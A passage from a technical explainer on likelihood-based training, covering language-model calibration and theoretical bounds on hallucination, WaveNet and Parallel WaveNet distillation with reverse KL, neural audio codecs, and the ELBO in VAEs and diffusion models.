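| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
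| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

Average error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The middle column shows that tuning accounts for over four-fifths of the rise, and the chat format accounts for the rest. Because post-training is compared as a single step, the results cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training.

Calibration depends heavily on how the confidence is read out. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the base models to write a percentage, the calibration errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. The good calibration of base models' answer probabilities therefore does not carry over to the confidence they state in writing. Tuned models also gave the same answer 16 to 27 percentage points more confidence on average, depending on the method, when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message.

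### From calibration to invented facts

A calibrated model can still produce false statements. A model with no information about a person's birthday should spread its probability over 365 dates. If the answers to such questions in the training text are nearly always dates, the model will also answer with a date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

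The usual name for a plausible falsehood of this kind is a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues bound its frequency by comparing generation with an easier task, which is to decide whether a given output is valid. Divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contain no errors. For the easier task, half of the test items are draws from the data distribution p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier here. It labels an item valid if it gives the item a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise labels it an error. The bound is

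```
err  ≥  2 · err_iiv  −  |V| / |E|  −  δ
```

- err is the probability that the model generates an error, which is q(E).
- err_iiv is the classifier's misclassification rate. The subscript stands for "Is-It-Valid".
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid outputs and errors.
- δ is the calibration gap from the rescaling argument, with the threshold at 1/|E|.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same item makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it contributes at least twice as much to generation errors as to misclassifications. If the classifier rejects valid items, those items lie below the threshold. If they make up 30% of the data, for example, the model must place 30% of its probability below the threshold, give or take δ. The valid items there have a total probability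 of at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the probability below the threshold falls on errors.

For a single unknown birthday, the bound is nearly exact. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates gives each one 1/365. This is below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and is wrong on half of the test items. With one valid date and δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

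The bound covers any cause of misclassification, including a model that cannot represent the relevant pattern. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, must give "her mind" the same probability after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". Kalai and colleagues show that its error rate on this pair is at least one half. A longer context would help this model, but more data would not. Kalai and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for errors in letter counting. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one.

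### Facts without a pattern

A longer context does not help with birthdays, since no rule connects a name to a date. The arbitrary-facts theorem covers this case. Each question has one correct answer, which nature picks at random and independently of all the others. The training text contains N question-and-answer pairs, some of which may answer "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by N. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

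```
err  ≥  sr  −  2 / min|E_c|  −  (35 + 6 ln N) / √N  −  δ
```

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and the minimum runs over all questions. The 2 counts the valid responses, which are the correct answer and "I don't know".

Suppose 20% of the training pairs about birthdays are singletons. With 364 possible wrong dates, the second term is 0.0055. The third term allows for chance in a finite sample and depends heavily on N.

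| Training pairs N | Singleton rate | Wrong-answer term | Finite-sample term | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.20 | 0.0055 | 0.0146 | 0.180 − δ |
| 1 million | 0.20 | 0.0055 | 0.1179 | 0.077 − δ |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.0055 | 0.3291 | none (negative) |

The errors come from questions that the training data never answered, not from the singletons, which a model can memorise. The singleton rate is the Good–Turing estimate of how often a new question will be unanswered in this sense. Kalai and colleagues observe that the correct answers to those questions could just as well be drawn after training ends, because nothing in the data depends on them. A classifier judging such answers is wrong half the time on average, so the factor of 2 in the general bound gives an error rate equal to the share of unanswered questions.

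A matching upper bound shows that calibrated models need not do much worse. An algorithm can memorise all the answers it has seen, guess uniformly elsewhere and abstain as often as the text does. With 100 million pairs and the same singleton rate, its error rate is at most 0.201, again with 99% probability.

The theorem explains errors about some kinds of facts better than others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which proved an earlier version without questions or abstentions, uses the example of posts about what somebody ate for lunch. Perhaps half of such facts appear only once in the training data, in which case about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes would be invented. Titles of published articles usually appear in many places, and arithmetic follows rules, so the theorem doesn't explain errors in either. Invented references, a notorious failure of early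 chatbots, need another explanation, such as limited model capacity.

### Abstaining, and giving up calibration

The bound sets a minimum for the sum of err and δ. A model that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training text always answers with a date, this model has an infinite cross-entropy and a δ of 1, which satisfies the bound. Kalai and colleagues give the more useful example of a system that answers from a database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. Their result therefore concerns base models, because minimising cross-entropy keeps δ small. They reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for language models in general.

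Kalai and colleagues also argue that the way developers grade models discourages abstention. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains. They propose stating a confidence target in the question. With a target of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and an abstention scores 0, so a model that maximises its expected score should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. It is less certain whether benchmark grading accounts for much of the guessing in actual models, since they did not train models under both scoring rules and compare them.

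Miscalibration alone does not protect against errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work in the original setting without questions and define the innovation rate as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. With a probability of at least 1 − γ,

```
rate of false statements  ≥  innovation rate · ( 1 − K / (γ · |U|) )
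```

If unseen statements outnumber true ones by 10,000 to 1 and γ is 0.01, at least 99% of what the model produces beyond its training data is false. The formula doesn't include calibration or the size of the training set. In this setting, a model can avoid falsehoods entirely only if it never produces anything new.

The conclusion is close to its own assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for statements about what strangers ate for lunch but false for sums, because a model that has learned addition can produce new true statements. Das and Srivastava also tested the relationship where the assumption probably fails, using simple word-count models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and automatic judges decided whether each new text could be a review, and the share of failures closely tracked the innovation rate.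 Das and Srivastava leave open whether modern language models behave the same way.

### Experiments with facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one, on 10,000 film records with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Under the theorem, this share can be below the singleton rate only if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate.

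Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers on synthetic biographies with seven attributes each. Again, a lower singleton rate meant fewer invented facts. In a second experiment, they deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. They trained T5-Small on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, normally for the first two-thirds of the run and then with 5% of the examples repeated ten times. Invented facts fell by about 40%. They suggest that the repetition moves probability towards well-learned facts and away from the uncertain region where rare truths and falsehoods look alike.

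The effect depends on the architecture. Late repetition also helped T5-Large, but it increased the rate of invented facts in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which are closer in design to today's chat models. Early repetition reduced that rate by 8–10% in the GPT-2 models and made little difference in T5. Adding miscalibration is therefore not a general remedy. Even in T5-Small, where it worked, accuracy on direct questions levelled off after the change, whereas it kept improving under normal training. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they are irrelevant.

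The 2026 journal version lists Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the experiments examine, as its reviewers. Das and Srivastava repeated the word-count part of the study as a baseline and found that every new statement was false, so the innovation and hallucination rates were identical. They did not repeat the check for the transformers.

### Validity against breadth

A model that abstains or only repeats its training data avoids errors by leaving out valid outputs. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied how much a generator must leave out to avoid errors, using a game without probabilities. An adversary secretly picks a language (a set of valid strings) from a known list and reveals its members one by one. After each, the generator must produce a string it has not yet seen, and it never learns whether its output was valid. It wins if all its outputs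 are valid from some point on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can always win, even though Gold had shown in 1967 that identifying the language from such examples is impossible in general.

The winning strategy is cautious. Suppose the list consists of "all whole numbers from −1 upwards", "all whole numbers from −2 upwards" and so on, plus "all whole numbers". After the adversary has revealed numbers down to −5, nobody can tell whether −6 is valid. A generator that produces only new positive numbers never makes an error, but it misses all the negative ones. A generator that tries to cover the whole language must at some point include everything below −5, in case every number is valid, and it is then wrong if the language stops at −5. Waiting does not help, because after each new lowest number it is still unclear whether the next one down is valid.

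Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that whenever a language is impossible to identify, a large class of generators can achieve validity or full breadth, but not both. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently reached similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extends the conclusion to all the formal definitions of breadth in that earlier work. Maximum likelihood favors breadth because it is a mode-covering objective.

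These definitions require a generator to cover nearly all of the language, and a weaker definition changes the answer. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proves that a generator can be valid in the limit and still cover a positive fraction of the language. In the example, the positive numbers make up about half of all whole numbers. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examines how large the fraction can be, using two measures of density.

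None of these results predicts an error rate for a real model, because the adversary may choose the worst possible language and order of examples. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) comes somewhat closer to practice by letting the generator make errors at a fixed rate indefinitely. It proves that for every combination of error rate and density, some collection of languages permits exactly that combination and nothing stricter. It leaves open when a generator can gain breadth by making errors at a higher rate.

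## Audio: WaveNet and Parallel WaveNet

One second of speech contains about three words, but a computer stores it as 16,000 or more amplitudes, which are measurements of the sound wave at regular intervals. In *WaveNet* (2016), van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the chain rule directly to these amplitudes. A year later, much of the same team introduced Parallel WaveNet, a faster model trained on its own output with a reverse-KL loss. The two systems therefore use opposite directions of KL on the same kind of data.

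### One amplitude at a time

Recordings usually store each amplitude as a 16-bit whole number, so a softmax over all possible values would need 65,536 outputs. WaveNet uses 256 levels instead. Evenly spaced levels would be too coarse for quiet sounds, so the program first stretches the quiet part of the range with a formula called µ-law, where x is an amplitude between −1 and 1:

```
f(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + 255·|x|) / ln 256
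```

Amplitudes below a tenth of the maximum then take up 59% of the range. Listeners rated natural speech almost as highly after this rounding (4.46) as before it (4.55) on a naturalness scale from 1 to 5.

The network takes the preceding amplitudes as input and gives a probability to each of the 256 possible levels of the next one. The softmax makes no assumption about the shape of this distribution, so it can have two separate peaks, for example. The loss summed over a recording is exactly the negative log-likelihood of the rounded sound. A model that gave all levels equal probability would have a loss of 8 bits per amplitude, or 128,000 bits per second of sound. Because the likelihood is exact, van den Oord and colleagues could use held-out recordings to tune the network and check for overfitting.

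As with text, the network makes all its predictions at once in training but generates one amplitude at a time. In a later benchmark on one graphics processor, WaveNet generated 172 amplitudes per second. One second of sound contains 24,000 amplitudes, so it takes about 140 seconds to generate.

A WaveNet trained without text on 44 hours of speech from 109 people produced word-like babble with realistic intonation. It could not form sentences, partly because it read only the last 300 milliseconds of audio, about two or three speech sounds. It also reproduced the recording quality, the room acoustics and the sounds of the speakers' breathing and mouth movements. These features are part of the data, so leaving them out would raise the loss. When WaveNet was also given text, its English speech scored 4.21 for naturalness, compared with 3.86 for the best earlier system, which joined recorded fragments.

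### A student that generates everything at once

Van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel WaveNet*, removed the bottleneck with an inverse autoregressive flow, which is one of the invertible transformations that give exact likelihoods. It starts from independent random numbers z₁, z₂, … and computes each amplitude as

```
xₜ = zₜ · s(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) + µ(z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)
```

where s and µ are outputs of a network. All the random numbers exist from the start, so the program can compute every amplitude at the same time. The reverse calculation is slow. To find the likelihood of an existing recording, the program must recover each z from its amplitude, and this requires all the earlier z's. Training the model by maximum likelihood would therefore be impractical.

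The model instead learns as a student from a teacher, which is a WaveNet already trained by maximum likelihood on recordings. The student generates a waveform, and the teacher computes the probability of every amplitude in it at once, as if it were a recording. The teacher stays fixed, and the student's parameters change to reduce this loss:

```
KL(student || teacher)  =  cross-entropy − student entropy

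cross-entropy    =  average of −ln p_teacher(x) over the student's waveforms x
student entropy  =  average of −ln p_student(x) over the same waveforms
```

This loss is the reverse KL with the teacher in place of the data distribution, which makes it computable. The entropy is also easy to compute because, given the earlier random numbers, each amplitude follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve of width s, whose entropy is ln s + 2 nats. Doubling every width adds 0.69 nats per amplitude.

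The cross-entropy alone would be a reward objective, with the teacher's log-probability as the reward for each waveform. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the best student would put all its probability on the waveform to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. A single amplitude is enough to show this. Suppose the teacher's distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the student's is also a Gaussian with mean 0.

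| Student's standard deviation | Cross-entropy (nats) | Student entropy (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.419 | 1.419 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.044 | 0.726 | 0.318 |
| 0.1 | 0.924 | −0.884 | 1.808 |
| 0 | 0.919 | −∞ | ∞ |

The cross-entropy falls as the student narrows and is lowest when the student always produces zero. Subtracting the entropy moves the minimum to a standard deviation of 1, where the student matches the teacher. (The entropy can be negative because the amplitude is continuous.)

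### Why the most probable waveform is a bad sample

In an appendix, van den Oord and colleagues report that waveforms chosen only for their probability under the teacher are almost completely silent, even when the teacher also receives the text. They say any good model of the data would have this property, so it is not a flaw in the teacher. Their example is white noise, in which each amplitude is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. White noise sounds like a steady hiss, but the most probable value of each amplitude is zero, so the most probable waveform is silence.

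One second of this hiss is 24,000 numbers, which define a point in 24,000-dimensional space with silence at the origin. The point's squared distance from the origin is the sum of the squared amplitudes. Each square averages 1 and the random deviations mostly cancel, so the sum is close to 24,000 and the distance is close to √24,000, or about 155. Over 99% of one-second clips lie within 2 units of that distance. Yet the probability density at the origin is e¹²⁰⁰⁰ times the density at that distance.

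The developers of Stan, a statistical programming language, explain that probability is density times volume, and that the density is highest around the mode but the volume there is small. Suppose two thin shells of equal thickness surround the origin, one at the typical distance and the other at half that distance. The outer shell's density is lower by a factor of about 2 to the power 13,000, but its volume is larger by a factor of 2 to the power 23,999, so a sample is far more likely to fall in the outer shell.

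A high-probability output can thus be atypical. A typical sample has a negative log-probability close to the entropy of the distribution, here 1.419 nats per amplitude, while silence has 0.919. The same distinction applies to the biased coin in the discussion of text decoding. Speech is more predictable than white noise, but consonants such as "s" and "f" consist largely of noise, and sampling at too low a temperature muffles them.

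The most probable waveform also depends on how the data are stored, which is another reason not to aim for it. If a program stores each standard Gaussian amplitude x as eˣ, the stored value with the highest density is 1/e, which corresponds to an amplitude of −1 instead of 0. Storing the data this way does not change the KL divergence.

### The extra losses

With the entropy term included, a perfect student would copy the teacher's distribution, but actual students fell short. Van den Oord and colleagues found that this loss alone did not produce natural speech, because the student could achieve a low loss with quiet audio. They added a power loss, which discourages whispering by comparing the energy in each frequency band with that of a real recording. A perceptual loss uses a network that recognises speech sounds to penalise bad pronunciation. A contrastive loss penalises waveforms to which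 the teacher assigns high probability whatever the text, by subtracting 0.3 times the student's divergence from a teacher given a different text.

Listeners compared the student trained with KL and the power loss against an older system that joins recorded fragments of speech. They preferred the student 60% of the time and the older system 15% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Adding the perceptual loss changed these figures to 66% and 10%. Also adding the contrastive loss left them almost unchanged, at 65% and 9%, but made the speech less noisy. The power loss uses real recordings, so the student learns from them as well as from the teacher.

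Later experiments confirmed that a low divergence does not guarantee good sound. Ping, Peng and Chen (2018), in *ClariNet*, simplified the method by using Gaussian distributions for both teacher and student. Training on KL alone again produced whispering voices, so they added a loss that compares spectrograms (charts of energy by frequency and time). Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *FloWaveNet*, trained similar students with and without the spectrogram loss. The student trained on KL alone had a lower divergence from the teacher (0.040, against 0.134 with both losses), but its speech was quiet and distorted. If these figures are averages per amplitude, as in ClariNet's loss, 0.040 nats adds up to about 880 nats over one second of their audio, much as small divergences per token add up over a long text.

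Kim and colleagues attribute the poor sound to mode collapse, which fits the usual account of reverse KL. But the direction of the divergence may not be the whole cause. Ping and colleagues trained otherwise identical students with forward and reverse KL, and listeners rated them 4.12 and 4.16, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison is limited because both students were also trained with the spectrogram loss, and because the forward version averaged over the student's waveforms instead of the teacher's, so it was not a true forward KL over whole waveforms.

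### Listening tests and speed

When trained with all its loss terms, the Parallel WaveNet student scored 4.41 for naturalness, the same as its teacher, while the system that joins recorded speech fragments scored 4.19. The teacher scored higher than the original WaveNet's 4.21 because it used higher-resolution audio, with 24,000 samples per second instead of 16,000 and 16 bits per sample instead of 8. The student generated over 500,000 audio samples per second, about 20 times faster than real time and nearly 3,000 times faster than the teacher. Google deployed the student in Google Assistant.

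The student and teacher could have equal scores but different distributions, because a listener who rates one clip at a time cannot tell whether the student produces as many different readings of a sentence as the teacher. Any such difference may hardly matter for this product, since text, timing and pitch are already inputs to the model.

FloWaveNet showed that a parallel model can also learn by maximum likelihood alone. Each of its layers changes half the values by an amount that depends on the other half, so both generation and likelihood calculation are fast. Kim and colleagues compared it with their own versions of the other models.

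| | Trained by | Naturalness | Amplitudes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | – | 4.67 | – |
| Gaussian WaveNet | Likelihood | 4.46 | 44 |
| FloWaveNet | Likelihood | 3.95 | 420,000 |
| Student of the ClariNet type | Reverse KL and spectrogram loss | 3.75 | 470,000 |

FloWaveNet also had a lower test likelihood than the Gaussian WaveNet, so generating in parallel still meant a worse fit, even with simpler training. Its voice trembled when the starting noise had its full standard deviation of 1, and Kim and colleagues got the best sound at 0.8. For one second of their audio, this reduces the noise's distance from the origin from about 148 to about 119, well away from the shell where typical samples lie. At a standard deviation of 0, constant tones appeared. As with temperature in text, moving moderately away from typical samples can improve the output of an imperfect model.

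### Likelihood over codes

Most audio generators no longer predict amplitudes. In *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025), Dieleman, one of WaveNet's creators, explains that most of the information in a sound recording makes no audible difference, but training with likelihood on the raw signal makes a model use capacity on it. In the white-noise example, a WaveNet must account for 24,000 random numbers per second, although a listener hears only a hiss.

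Developers therefore train two systems in turn. The first is a codec, in which an encoder compresses the sound into a short sequence of codes from a fixed list and a decoder turns the codes back into sound. The second generates codes, and is often a language model trained by maximum likelihood while the encoder stays fixed. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts 50 codes for each second of speech, choosing each from a list of 65,536. The 50 codes carry at most 800 bits, compared with 384,000 bits for a second of sound stored as 24,000 16-bit amplitudes, and the model generates them in 50 steps instead of 24,000.

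The codec itself is usually not trained by maximum likelihood. *Do Neural Codecs Generalize?* (2026) describes the standard recipe as reconstruction and quantisation losses combined with adversarial training, as in generative adversarial networks. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) multiplies the weight of its waveform and spectrogram losses by 0.9999 at every training step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps, so that the adversarial signal has more influence later in training.

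The guarantees of maximum likelihood then apply to the codes. A perfect generator of codes would reproduce the distribution of recordings that have passed through the codec, including any distortion it adds. If the decoder is deterministic, the T5Gemma-TTS figures allow at most 2^800 one-second waveforms, out of 2^384,000 possible at that resolution. The decoder almost certainly cannot produce a held-out recording exactly, so the complete system gives that recording zero probability and has infinite cross-entropy on raw sound, however good its likelihood on codes.

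The sound can also change while the likelihood stays the same. *EntangleCodec* (2026) refines its decoder with an adversarial loss while the encoder and codes stay frozen, and T5Gemma-TTS uses a decoder tuned on Japanese speech with an unchanged encoder. In both cases a recording still gets the same codes, so a generator assigns them the same log-likelihood. Dieleman notes that adversarial losses tend to make a decoder drop modes, and considers this desirable for fine texture because the lost variety is imperceptible. Such a system can therefore cover the variety of words and voices in its codes while its decoder produces only one version of each hiss.

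Code likelihoods from different codecs are not comparable either, because a new codec changes the data that the generator predicts. *LLM-Codec* (2026) retrained a codec to emit more predictable codes and cut the perplexity per code by a factor of 35, or 3.6 nats. This drop alone does not show that the codes became more useful, since a codec that always emitted the same code would have a perplexity of 1 but carry no information about the sound. The evidence that they did is a test of speech coherence, on which language models trained on the new codes scored 61.6%, against 48–50% for the alternatives. *Rethinking Speech Codecs* (2026) also makes predictability by a language model part of codec training.

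Other systems drop the fixed list and predict continuous latents, short vectors of real numbers. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Audio Language Modeling with Continuous-valued Tokens and Masked Next-Token Prediction*, replace the softmax with a small diffusion model that generates each vector. Their model improved two automatic quality scores by 20% and 40% over AudioGen, an earlier model that predicts discrete codes. *Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens* (2026) also uses continuous vectors. With a diffusion model in place of the softmax, the training loss is no longer an exact likelihood, even for the latents.

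## Images: diffusion models and the likelihood bound

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The probability of a photograph under the model is a sum over all the paths that lead from noise to that photograph, which is impractical to compute directly. Developers therefore train the model to maximize a lower bound on its log-likelihood, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

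### A bound from Jensen's inequality

The bound applies to any model that first draws a hidden quantity z, called a latent variable, and then turns it into data x. The variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in 2013, is a simple example. It draws a short list of numbers z from a standard Gaussian, and a network called the decoder converts this code into a distribution over images. The probability of an image is an average over all codes:

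```
q(x)  =  Σ_z  q(z) · q(x|z)
```

(For continuous codes, an integral replaces the sum.) One could try to estimate this average from random codes, but almost none of them would produce the photograph in question. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2024), in *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models*, note that the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the length of the code. A VAE therefore has a second network, the encoder, which takes the photograph as input and gives a distribution r(z|x) over codes likely to have produced it. Multiplying and dividing by r gives the bound:

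```
log q(x)  =  log Σ_z  r(z|x) · [ q(z) q(x|z) / r(z|x) ]
          ≥      Σ_z  r(z|x) · log [ q(z) q(x|z) / r(z|x) ]   =   ELBO
```

The second line uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

Lai and colleagues show that the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution r(z|x) to the model's distribution of codes given the image. Suppose there are only two codes, equally probable, and the image has probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Then q(x) is 0.5 and the log-likelihood is −0.693 nats. An encoder that gives both codes equal probability yields a bound of −0.916, which is 0.223 too low. Given the image, the correct probabilities of the codes are 0.8 and 0.2, and an encoder that outputs these yields a bound of exactly −0.693.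 The ELBO can therefore rise because the model fits the data better or because the encoder improves, and you can't tell which from the ELBO alone.

For a VAE, the ELBO splits into two terms:

```
ELBO  =  average of log q(x|z) over the encoder's codes  −  KL( r(z|x) || q(z) )
```

The first term favours codes from which the decoder can reconstruct the image. The second keeps the codes close to the Gaussian that the model samples to generate new images. If the decoder is powerful enough to model the data without a code, the second term can cause the encoder to give every image the same distribution of codes. Changing the code then no longer changes the output.

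### Why squared error averages the possibilities

In a common design, the decoder outputs an image that serves as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian density is the squared distance from the mean, divided by twice the variance, plus a constant. Because the variance is fixed, maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising squared error.

Take a single pixel that is +1 or −1 with equal chance. A guess g has an expected squared error of

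```
½(1 − g)²  +  ½(−1 − g)²   =   1 + g²
```

which is lowest at g = 0, a value that the pixel never takes. In general, the best guess under squared error is the mean of the possibilities. Lai and colleagues identify this as the reason that VAEs often produce blurry images: where the codes of different photographs overlap, the best decoder output is a weighted average of those photographs.

The single Gaussian causes this problem because it cannot represent two peaks. Even if training could also adjust the width, the best Gaussian for this pixel would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This mode covering would put the highest density at 0, where there are no data.

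One remedy is a chain of latent variables, each generated from the one before. Hierarchical VAEs have this form but are hard to train. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker report that, in early studies, models whose encoders worked upwards from the image typically could not use more than two layers of latent variables. Lai and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to training the encoder and decoder together. Diffusion models keep the chain but replace the learned encoder with a fixed procedure.

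### Adding noise and learning to remove it

In Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the fixed procedure adds Gaussian noise to an image in 1,000 steps. Step t shrinks the current image slightly and adds noise of variance βₜ, which grows from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. The result of the first t steps has a simple form:

```
xₜ  =  aₜ · x₀  +  sₜ · ε          with  aₜ² + sₜ² = 1
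```

Here x₀ is the original image and ε is standard Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each colour value of each pixel. By step 1,000, aₜ has fallen to 0.006, so almost nothing of the image remains. The formula also lets the training program produce an image at any noise level without going through the earlier steps.

Generation runs the chain backwards. It begins with pure noise and draws each slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian whose mean comes from a neural network. Applying Jensen's inequality with the noisy images x₁ to x₁₀₀₀ as the latent variables gives

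```
−ELBO  =   KL( r(x₁₀₀₀|x₀) || pure noise )
         + Σ  average of KL( r(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, x₀) || q(xₜ₋₁|xₜ) )      for t = 2 … 1000
         − average of log q(x₀|x₁)
```

The first term contains nothing trainable and is negligible, at about 0.00001 bits per colour value. Each term in the sum measures the divergence between the model's backward step and the correct backward step given the original image. The correct step is a Gaussian with a known formula. The model's step is also a Gaussian, with a fixed variance σₜ², so the divergence depends on the network only through the squared distance between the two means, divided by 2σₜ².

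Ho and colleagues have the network predict the noise ε instead of the mean. Either determines the other, because xₜ is known. Each term in the sum then becomes, up to a constant,

```
wₜ · ‖ ε − ε̂(xₜ, t) ‖²          wₜ  =  βₜ² / ( 2 σₜ² (1 − βₜ) sₜ² )
```

where ε̂ is the network's prediction. Training therefore repeats a simple routine: pick a photograph and a random noise level, add the noise, predict it, and take a gradient step to reduce the squared error. As with teacher forcing in text, the network never reads its own output during training.

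### How small steps reach both values

Every prediction in this procedure is still an average. For the pixel that is +1 or −1, the best prediction of the original value from a noisy value xₜ is tanh(aₜxₜ/sₜ²). The table shows this prediction for xₜ = 0.3.

| Share of variance from the original pixel (aₜ²) | Best prediction of the original pixel |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

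At high noise the prediction is close to 0, the same useless average as before. But the sampling program does not output it. It uses the predicted noise to make a small correction and then adds a little fresh noise:

```
xₜ₋₁  =  [ xₜ − (βₜ/sₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t) ] / √(1 − βₜ)   +   σₜ · (fresh noise)
```

If the value moves above zero by chance, the next predictions are closer to +1 than to −1 and push it further up. The reverse happens below zero, so by symmetry half of the runs end near +1 and half near −1.

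Each backward step can be a Gaussian because, as Ho and colleagues note, the true backward steps are nearly Gaussian when the forward steps are small. A thousand such steps can produce a distribution with many separate peaks. If the model went from noise to image in one large step, it would again produce a single Gaussian centred on the average.

### What the simple loss drops

Ho and colleagues obtained their best images with a simplified loss that sets every weight wₜ to 1, which is a large change. The following table uses their noise levels and a variance of βₜ for each backward step, one of the two choices they found to work about equally well.

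| Step t | Scale of the image (aₜ) | Scale of the noise (sₜ) | Weight in the bound | Weight in the simple loss, relative to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.273 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.947 | 0.321 | 0.010 | 99 |
| 300 | 0.630 | 0.777 | 0.005 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 98 |

The bound weights an error at step 2, where the noise is nearly invisible, over 50 times as heavily as the same error at step 300. The simple loss drops this extra weight, so the network can use more of its capacity for the harder task of removing heavy noise.

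On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training on the full bound gave a negative log-likelihood of at most 3.70 bits per colour value, against 3.75 for the simple loss. The simple loss produced much better images, with a Fréchet inception distance (a comparison with real images, where lower is better) of 3.17, against 13.51 for the full bound.

The two losses have the same ideal solution. Lai and colleagues point out that the best prediction at each noise level is the average noise given xₜ, whatever positive weight the level has. The weights affect the result because one imperfect network makes the predictions for all noise levels, and reducing its errors at one level can increase them at another.

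### Weighted losses as bounds on noisy data

Later diffusion models use a variety of losses that look unrelated to likelihood. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, put all the common ones into one formula. Let λ be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio aₜ²/sₜ², so that a high λ means little noise. Then

```
loss  =  ½ ∫  w(λ) · average of ‖ ε − ε̂ ‖²  dλ
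```

The losses differ only in the weighting w. When w(λ) = 1 at every noise level, the loss is the negative ELBO, up to a constant. The loss depends on the lowest and highest noise levels used in training but not on the spacing of the levels between them, though the spacing does affect how quickly training converges.

Kingma and Gao prove that every such loss is a weighted combination of ELBOs, one for each noise level. A case with three noise levels shows why. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the errors at low, medium and high noise, each counted as in the bound. The negative ELBO for clean images is e₁ + e₂ + e₃, leaving out constants. If the images to be modelled already contain a little noise, the model does not have to remove it, so their negative ELBO is e₂ + e₃. For very noisy images it is e₃ alone. Now take a loss with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 1:

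```
0.2·e₁ + 0.7·e₂ + 1.0·e₃   =   0.2·(e₁ + e₂ + e₃)  +  0.5·(e₂ + e₃)  +  0.3·e₃
```

This is the negative ELBO for a dataset in which 20% of the images are clean, 50% slightly noisy and 30% very noisy. Any weighting that never decreases as the noise increases, which Kingma and Gao call monotonic, can be interpreted in the same way. If the weights are 0.2, 1 and 0.5, however, the last coefficient on the right is −0.5, which cannot be a proportion of the images in a dataset.

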